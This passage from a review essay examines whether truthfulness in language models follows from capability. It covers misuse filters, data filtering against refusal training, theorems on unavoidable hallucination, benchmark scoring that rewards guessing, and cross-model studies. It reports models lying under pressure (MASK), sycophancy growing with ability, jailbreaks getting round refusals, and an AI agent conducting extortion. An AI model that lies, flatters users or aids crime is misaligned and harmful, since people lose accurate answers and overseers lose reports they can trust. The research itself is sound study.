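If the result is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the value it destroys. Suppose there is one phishing request for every 1,000 honest requests for an email, and a phishing email does 50 times as much harm as an honest one does good. A clumsy filter blocks 80% of the phishing requests and 40% of the honest ones. The result is 0.001 × 50 × 2 = 0.1, so the filter destroys ten times as much value as the harm it prevents. Suppose instead that the filter is for a drug-discovery model that could also help design toxins. If misuse is just as rare and the filter just as clumsy, but one misuse does 100,000 times as much harm as a legitimate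 use does good, the result is 200 and the filter is clearly worth having.

These invented numbers show that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can hold for email without holding for every kind of misuse. On biological weapons, they argue that the information is already on the internet, that the hard part is the laboratory work, and that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped. That view was easier to defend in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. It also acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how much the practical barriers still hold people back.

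Anderljung and Hazell use "capability" for what a person can do with the tools available. By this definition, checking users' identities and filtering a model's output are both capability restrictions. In the product, identity checks reduce N, the number of people with access, but leave c unchanged because the model can still do everything it could before.

### Malicious use and malfunction

Lists of AI risks usually separate intended harm from harm caused by a system's failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three categories. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include fabricated information, flawed code, misleading advice and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, come from wide adoption.

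*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, divides the risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system doesn't know that its output will do harm. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

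The two schemes classify some false statements differently. A model might write "this bridge can carry 40 tonnes" about a bridge that can carry ten. If a saboteur had asked for a false sign, Shah and colleagues would call this misuse, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would call it malicious use. If the model had the right figure but gave the higher one because an impatient lorry driver wanted to hear it, Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment. If the model had the wrong figure, they would call it a mistake. The safety report would classify both of these cases as malfunctions.

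Shah and colleagues list "improving AI capabilities" as the first remedy for mistakes. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training, and monitoring and access controls in case that fails. Their plan therefore treats false beliefs largely as a capability problem and lying as a separate problem, which fits the distinction between belief and statement. But this judgement about remedies isn't evidence that the causes are separate. The boundary is also blurry, because Shah and colleagues define knowing very broadly, to include an "instinctive" bias the model has learned. A model that has learned to agree with drivers might be misaligned by that definition even if it never considered the true figure.

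### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Developers can protect against misuse by changing either what a model tends to do or what it is able to do. Refusal training, which teaches a model during post-training to decline harmful requests, is a clear example of an add-on because it changes the model's disposition but leaves its knowledge in place. People keep finding ways around refusals, and anyone who can retrain a model can usually remove them. An earlier study by Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, described the effect of such later training as a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that hardly change.

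The alternative is to prevent the model from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, leaving the text unfiltered for one model and filtering it for others. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. A small AI classifier could then check whether the flagged documents were really about the unwanted subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the main training set. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

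The researchers tested what the models had learned with questions from a public benchmark on related but harmless facts. The original multiple-choice questions were too easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

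O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on the missing subject to see how quickly they would learn it. The filtered models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. That training, equal to about 0.05% of the models' pretraining, did not fully restore the knowledge. By the Codex paper's standard, which allows only a little extra training, the filtered models lacked the capability, while the models with ordinary safeguards had it all along. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and think gathering good training material may be the greater obstacle.

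Slow relearning may have another explanation. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) took the models from this study and changed some of one model's internal numbers without affecting its outputs. This change alone reversed which model relearned faster. The speed of relearning therefore depends partly on how a network stores what it knows, so slow relearning can't by itself prove that a model lacked the knowledge. The test scores before any retraining are better evidence that the filtered models did not know the material.

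Filtering also removes knowledge without removing the skill of using it. The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer, as they would if they could search the web. Filtering can also remove unrelated material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the target material, but only 44% of what it flagged was on target. It is not yet clear whether filtering can work for subjects like cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining as a model that had only had its data filtered.

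The cases where filtering fails are the most interesting result for the dispute about truthfulness. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models *easier* to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which need no special knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reaches a similar view of the evidence so far, and adds that filtering has not worked durably for narrow scientific topics either. If this distinction holds, a developer could keep a model ignorant of a subject by leaving it out of the training text, but leaving out lies would not make the model honest, because a model can tell a lie it has never read. None of these studies tested honesty, so this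 is only a guess.

### Accuracy helps the misuser too

Accuracy and reliability make a model more useful to someone who wants to do harm, unlike refusals, which make it less useful to them. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, an extortion attack carried out by an AI agent. The agent at one point rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds, but it may have hallucinated the payment address it gave the victim. If so, the criminals could not have collected any money, and a more truthful model would have been better at extortion.

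The same goes for reliability. If a plan has ten steps and the system gets each right 90% of the time, independently, the plan succeeds about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. This applies whether the plan is to commit fraud or file a tax return. Misuse can therefore increase because models have become more accurate and reliable, and in this respect both properties are like capabilities and unlike refusals.

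Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a related argument about future systems with general intelligence. A system that faithfully does what people want also helps people who want something terrible. They think a system can in principle be aligned without increasing the risk of misuse, but that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase it.

Honesty is more complicated because its effect on misuse depends on whom the model is honest with. A fraudster wants the model to tell him honestly how his fraud is going and to lie to his victims. Training a model to be honest with everyone would give him accurate reports but make it harder for him to deceive his victims, at least until he found a way to mislead them with true statements.

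## What mathematical results say about unavoidable errors and abstaining

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. It could have avoided these errors by saying that it didn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* begins with this example and works out which errors a model has to make. In April 2026, Nature published a version with added experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

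### Sorting valid statements from errors

A base model writes text that resembles its training text, but someone could also use it to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that is bad at this sorting must make errors when it writes, as long as it is calibrated in a particular sense.

Let V be the set of valid statements, which includes "I don't know", and E the set of plausible errors. These sets contain |V| and |E| statements. The training text follows a distribution p and contains no errors, so the model's mistakes can't have been copied from it. The model is a distribution p̂, which gives each statement a probability. Its error rate, err, is the chance that a statement it generates belongs to E.

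In the "is it valid?" problem, half the test items come from the training text and the other half are errors picked at random. To sort them with a language model, we call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv. The bound is then:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

|V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, compares how often the model's own output and the training text land above the threshold. If T is the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|.

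The proof treats the two kinds of sorting error separately. If the rule accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, but the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the rule instead rejects valid statements that make up a fifth of the training text, those statements are a tenth of the test. When δ is near zero, about a fifth of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so err is again about twice err_iiv.

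We can check this on a model that has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Since 1/365 is below 1/364, the rule rejects every date. It correctly rejects the 364 wrong dates but also rejects the true one, so err_iiv is one half. No date's probability is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.73%.

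### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Kalai and colleagues compare δ to a check on a weather forecaster. On days when she thinks rain is likely, her average forecast should match how often it rains. An auditor could check a language model by sampling its output and its training text, then comparing the share of each that is above the threshold.

Pretraining minimises a loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Suppose 90% of the model's output is above the threshold but only 70% of the training text is. We multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that the total is still 1. The loss changes by:

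log(1 + 0.9(s − 1)) − 0.7 log s

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which equals δ. Making s slightly smaller therefore lowers the loss, and training should find this improvement if the network is flexible enough to make it. A small change in s can lower the loss whenever δ is not zero. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give the general calculation in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT.

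A model can avoid errors by being miscalibrated, for example by always answering "I don't know". If people give that answer in 20% of the training text and the model gives it every time, the gap δ is 0.8. A model that only repeats statements from its training data also makes no errors, but it leaves out all the new true statements that more text of the same kind would contain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because post-training can move a model away from imitating text.

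Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but δ compares what the model writes with what people write. Kalai and colleagues say that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in their sense. Good calibration in the usual sense doesn't guarantee truth either. A model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, would have no calibration error.

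### Facts that appear only once

Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are about people whose birthdays are mentioned only once. If we deleted one mention at random, there would be a 20% chance that the birthday no longer appeared in the text. So the next new mention also has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. This is Alan Turing's estimate of the "missing mass", the total probability of cases that have not yet appeared.

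Nothing in the training text helps identify the right date for these people, so sorting true dates from false ones is no better than chance. This makes err_iiv at least 10% (half of 20%), and doubling it gives an error rate of at least about 20%.

The full theorem has some correction terms. With probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of examples, and |E| is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and no miscalibration, a 20% singleton rate guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million examples the guarantee falls below 8%, so it is close to the singleton rate only for very large amounts of text. The bound is close to the best possible, because the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated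 learner whose error rate is at most about sr. This learner memorises every birthday it has seen. For everyone else, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise guesses each date with equal probability.

The theorem also assumes that people ask about the same birthdays that the text mentions, in the same proportions. Users who asked only about celebrities would see far fewer errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the error term in an earlier version of the bound grows with the training corpus, so for a large enough corpus that version guarantees nothing.

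Models rarely get national capitals wrong, which fits the theory because the training text repeats them constantly. The theory explains invented book references less well, since authors publicise their work and most real references should appear several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the network, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The related model R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly found one. The more capable model fixed that error, but reasoning could not recover a birthday that nobody had written down.

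### Scores that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. Under right-or-wrong scoring, "I don't know" scores zero, while any answer that might be right has an expected score above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score abstaining lower than a flawed answer, because an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors can get 5 or 6.

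The remedy is to penalise errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model is right with probability q, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t), which is positive only if q is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, although the 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2.

Suppose two models have the same knowledge and face 100 questions. They are 95% sure of their answers to 60 questions and 25% sure of the other 40, and their confidence is accurate. One answers every question, and the other answers only when it is more than 75% sure.

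| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 67 | 33 | 0 | 67% | −32 |
| Abstainer | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57% | 48 |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy puts the guesser ten points ahead, even though it makes eleven times as many errors.

Real models show the same pattern on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered only 16.0% correctly, but it got 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. Kalai and colleagues then added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

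When told to guess, GPT-5-mini almost never abstained, so its original rate of abstaining was a disposition. Its choice of which questions to skip also reflected some ability. It was right on about 43% of the questions it originally answered, but on only about 9% of the extra questions it answered when told to guess, assuming its other answers stayed the same.

Kalai and colleagues call a test an "open rubric" if its questions state the scoring rule. They want developers to add such rules to the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh hundreds of tests that reward guessing. The right penalty for a wrong answer varies with the situation, but a model can adapt to the penalty if the test states it, as students do in exams with negative marking.

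They tried a simple consistency check on four models to see whether open rubrics would change which techniques developers adopt. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Each cell in the table gives the score per 100 questions without and then with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Errors cost 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, told to guess | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
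|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy when the question didn't state the rule, so a developer who cared about accuracy would drop it, but it raised every score when the rule was stated. The comparison slightly favors open rubrics, because models told to guess used a different check, in which they picked the better of their two answers and never abstained.

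Stating the rule was not enough to make the models cautious. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had refused every question. Open rubrics are also somewhat artificial, as Kalai and colleagues admit, since users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

### Can a model simply abstain?

According to OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The summary also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, however large the model or good its search, because some real-world questions are unanswerable. If so, models will always need the ability to abstain.

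The summary also states that avoiding hallucinations doesn't require the intelligence of a large model. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can respond that it can't answer a question in the language, but a model with some knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is. According to the summary, calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

All this favours the view that truthfulness is separate from general ability, but the Māori example is an easy case, because most models can answer some questions on a subject and not others. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains why calibration is not enough for such models. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. It also needs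 *discrimination*, which means higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing at random scores 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1. Yona and colleagues report that published results on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that scored 0.71 and got 25 of every 100 questions wrong. To cut its errors to 5, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 39 out of 75. At 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. The share of right answers withheld falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more, and they know of no method that scores this high on such questions.

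Abstaining without becoming useless therefore requires an ability that current models only partly have. Yona and colleagues suggest that models should also be able to give an answer and say how unsure they are. This would keep many of the correct answers that are lost under strict abstention.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give another reason to doubt that models can easily detect their own limits. They study a system with limited memory that has to tell arbitrary facts from plausible non-facts. Even with perfect data and optimal training, the system uses its memory most efficiently by assigning high confidence to some non-facts, rather than by abstaining or forgetting. The result is for an idealised setting, but it suggests that a small model may not always be able to detect gaps in its knowledge as easily as in the Māori case.

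*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further and says the incentive account is mistaken, because a language model has no mechanism for withholding the next token. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the SimpleQA questions.

### Proofs that no model is always right

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They treat a language model as a computer program and the truth as a function f, which has exactly one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some input for which its output differs from f's.

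The proof uses a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We list every model at every stage of training and number the possible questions. We define f so that the true answer to question 1 differs from what model 1 outputs, the true answer to question 2 differs from what model 2 outputs, and so on. Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If the true answer to question n differs from the outputs of all the first n models, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. All existing language models fit on such a list, so there is some f for which they are all wrong on infinitely many questions.

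This proves that no model is right about everything, but it doesn't show that a model has to state falsehoods. The formal definition counts "I don't know" as a mismatch because f allows only one correct output. Xu and colleagues accept that a model may refuse any number of questions, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in *some* formal world. But that world may be nothing like ours. For example, a pocket calculator is wrong in a world where 3 + 8 is 12. The system described in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* would never hallucinate in our world, because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

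A model can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still rarely be wrong in practice, because almost all of those inputs may be too long for anyone to type. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that even in pure logic, a program that always responds and never makes an error must abstain on some questions that have a provable answer. The result is about formal theories strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, in which some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No program that always responds can answer "yes" to every statement with a proof and "no" to every statement with a disproof, even if it may give any response to the rest, including "I don't know". The problem disappears for simpler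 theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Imamura stresses that the result is about the worst case and doesn't measure how often real models hallucinate.

### Why base models are calibrated about meanings

To abstain well, a model needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models have such an estimate, although nobody trains them for it. To measure a model's confidence, the researchers sample 50 answers to a question and group those that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". If the largest group has 35 answers, the model's confidence is 70%.

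Their explanation resembles the argument about δ. A model that is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70% could lower its loss by slightly reducing the probability of its most likely answer in all those cases. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that pretraining makes all the easy improvements. The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how often it would give each answer. It doesn't have to identify the correct answer.

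The theory therefore predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but may not be when they reason first, because they usually can't predict the result of a long calculation. The researchers tested this in more than 650 evaluations, on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. On mathematics problems, reasoning made them underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the samples. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training with rewards, which often disrupts it.

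Among the base models that answered directly, the more accurate ones were no better calibrated, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. This calibration exists before post-training, so it isn't an add-on, but it doesn't improve with general ability. The result supports OpenAI's claim that a small model can know its limits, at least on average over many questions. A user who sees only one answer doesn't benefit from this calibration unless the model also states its confidence.

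The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect it to hold for TruthfulQA. On a question about a broken mirror, for example, a model may give the superstitious answer in nearly every sample, and so be confident but wrong.

### Models that search and reason

Most of these results are about models that answer from memory. If a model can find an obituary online, it doesn't matter that the birthday appeared only once in its training text, or not at all. Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that can draw on outside knowledge. The scoring argument still applies, because it doesn't depend on how a model finds its answers. When a search finds nothing, a guess still has a better expected score than "I don't know".

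Yona and colleagues point out that a model with search still needs to recognise its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust a web page that contradicts what it has learned. Reasoning corrects some errors, such as miscounted letters, but it also removes the condition that Nakkiran and colleagues require for calibration. The theory of calibration is therefore weakest for hard problems that models solve in many steps.

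The theorems also simplify by treating each response as right, wrong or an abstention. This leaves out hedged answers such as "probably some time in autumn", which would have been a good answer about Kalai's birthday.

These mathematical results also don't show how much of the guessing in real products comes from bad incentives. The fact that guessing maximises a test score doesn't prove that training on such tests made a model guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing capability and bad incentives as causes, but their analysis doesn't separate the two. It proposes comparing obscure questions that have an answer with questions that have none. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, so its capability stays nearly constant while the honest response changes.

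## Comparisons across many models

If truthfulness is part of capability, more capable models should be more truthful, whether or not their developers have worked on truthfulness. Researchers can check this by giving many models the same tests and seeing whether truthfulness scores rise with capability scores. The answer depends heavily on which test of truthfulness they use.

### A single score for general ability

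Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for these studies in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many "AI safety" benchmarks mostly measure general ability, and that a developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They rescaled the benchmark scores so that all 12 sets had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted total that varies most across models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest, so this total works as a rough score for general ability. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models. The large model Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the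 tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Next they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. The mathematics scores of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%. The ability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 40% as low.

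| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | The model more often picks the truth over a misconception | 81.2% |
| Calibration, by Brier score | Confidence is closer to the outcome of each answer | 95.5% |
| Calibration, by RMS error | Confidence is closer to the success rate | 20.1% |
| Sycophancy | The model less often repeats the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
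| Jailbreaks, three kinds | The model resists more attempts to extract harmful output | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Hazardous knowledge, three subjects | The model knows less about weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The calibration rows use accuracy on a broad knowledge test instead of the combined score. All the figures are for models from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama-2 and Falcon 40B, so they may not hold for today's models.

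TruthfulQA's correlation with general ability is about as high as the one between the two entrance exams. Ren and colleagues conclude that among chat models it measures practically the same thing as accuracy. They warn of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. The correlation was also fairly high among base models, at 69.7%, although one might expect them to repeat the misconceptions in their training text. But the version of the test matters. The multiple-choice version mostly tests knowledge, because a model picks one answer from a list and can't earn credit for "No comment", as it could in the 2021 study.

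The two calibration results are compatible because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. It is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second has 0.24, where lower is better. RMS calibration error is zero for both because it compares confidence only with the success rate. More able models were hardly better calibrated than weaker ones by RMS calibration error, and the correlation among base models was only 2.5%. This agrees with the later finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that more accurate base models are no better calibrated. Chat models also had larger calibration errors than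 base models, by 11.5% on average.

Sycophancy, by contrast, increased with ability. More able models were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer, and the trend was nearly the same in base models, so post-training can't be the whole cause. Agreeing with a mistaken user means giving a false answer, so in the same generation of models, one kind of falsehood became rarer with ability while another became more common. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest distinguishing benchmarks of knowledge from benchmarks of propensity. Scores on a test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations also rose with ability (a correlation of 82.2%), while scores on a test of how ruthlessly they behave in text adventure games did not.

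The misuse results are nearly the opposite of the TruthfulQA result. Better models know more, including about pathogens and computer intrusion. That knowledge raises their truthfulness score but lowers their safety score on hazardous knowledge, so whether "safety" improves or worsens depends on which benchmark a developer reports.

### Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs

A false answer on TruthfulQA may be a mistake or a lie. Ren and colleagues published the MASK benchmark in 2025 to try to tell these apart on a large scale. It has 1,500 examples, each about one checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. The model is also asked separately about the same fact three times without any pressure, with two additional, indirect questions for yes-or-no facts.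 A second language model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares the answers.

A model whose neutral answers are inconsistent counts as having no belief about that fact. The researchers checked this procedure by hand on 150 examples and agreed with it on 86.4% of them.

Across 27 models, training computation correlated with accuracy at 87.3% and with honesty at −59.9%. The larger models had learned more facts but were, if anything, more likely to contradict them. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues think the more honest models' scores come more from design decisions and later training than from what the models learned in pretraining.

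The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With 27 models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −25% to −80%, and that range treats models from the same developer as independent. The scoring also favours models that know less, because a model can't lie about a fact if it has no belief about it. Suppose a smaller model has beliefs about half of the facts and a larger one about 90%, and each lies about half of the facts on which it has a belief. The smaller model then lies in 25% of the examples and the larger one in 45%. Larger models are also better at following instructions, and some pressure prompts are more or less instructions to state the falsehood.

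The differences between leading models are harder to explain away. Most had accurate beliefs on more than 70% of the examples, yet some lied more than twice as often as others. If honesty came with knowledge, models with similar knowledge should have been about equally honest.

### Base models of different sizes

A chat model's behavior reflects both its size and its post-training. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compares 63 base models from 16 families, each a set of models of different sizes from one developer. It tests ability with HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday description. It tests truthfulness with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA again, so the study does not measure lying, despite its title.

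For each pair of neighbouring model sizes in a family, Amin divides the change in TruthfulQA score by the change in HellaSwag score. A positive ratio means the two scores rose or fell together. In the OLMo family, HellaSwag rose by 13.9 points from the 1-billion- to the 7-billion-parameter model while TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1%, so the ratio is zero.

Across the eight models in the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the two scores moved in almost perfectly opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.989. Amin finds that above a critical size the scores tend to rise together instead. He estimates this size at 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia, with an interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The estimate varies by family, from 0.12 billion for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon, and the Phi and Qwen3 families show no opposition at any size he tested. Among the 27 models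 he places in the range where the scores rise together, the correlation is +0.71.

Across 34 frontier models from ten laboratories, Amin also reports a correlation of +0.72 between scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Amin describes this as the cooperative pattern continuing at the frontier, but the correlation shows only that models that are good at programming tend to be good at science, not whether truthfulness still rises with ability.

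Amin groups the models by whether their ratio is negative or positive, then calculates the correlation within each group. Models grouped because their scores rise together will tend to show a positive correlation. The Pythia result is also hard to reconcile with a threshold of 3.5 billion parameters, because two of the eight models are well above that size and the scores still fall almost exactly on one downward line. Falcon has only three models, which leaves two ratios for estimating where the sign changes.

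The data still support a more modest finding that fits the 2021 result. Among models trained on ordinary web text, small ones often did worse on common misconceptions as they got better at other tasks, while larger ones often did not. This decline was specific to TruthfulQA, since HellaSwag scores rose along with scores on science and general knowledge tests at nearly every model size. The model families that never showed the decline had curated training data, which suggests that text quality may matter more than size. This would make sense if models pick up misconceptions by imitating people, as Lin and colleagues argued, though Amin puts more weight on a bottleneck in the network's output layer. He concedes that newer families also differ from older ones in other parts of their training.

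### Hallucination in long conversations

Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from how people use assistants. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions, and a second language model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge sampled up to five claims from each response, looked up their sources and read the full text, including PDFs. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support the claim. The judge agreed with human readers on 97% of decisions about whether a source was correct and 87.9% of decisions about its content.

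A true statement with an invented reference counts as a hallucination, and the rates are high partly because citing obscure sources from memory is very hard. Rates still fell as models got larger. Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 series, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest, to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. The newer GPT-5.2 had a lower rate than GPT-5, at 58.8%.

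Reasoning before answering helped some models. It reduced GPT-5's hallucination rate to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's to 53.8%, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did slightly worse than its ordinary one, at 76.8% against 75.8%. More reasoning did not reliably help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most, while Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% throughout. Fan and colleagues note that models write longer answers with more claims when they reason more, which gives them more opportunities for error. This can't be the full explanation, because the rate is a share of claims, and longer answers would raise it only if the extra claims were more often wrong than the rest.

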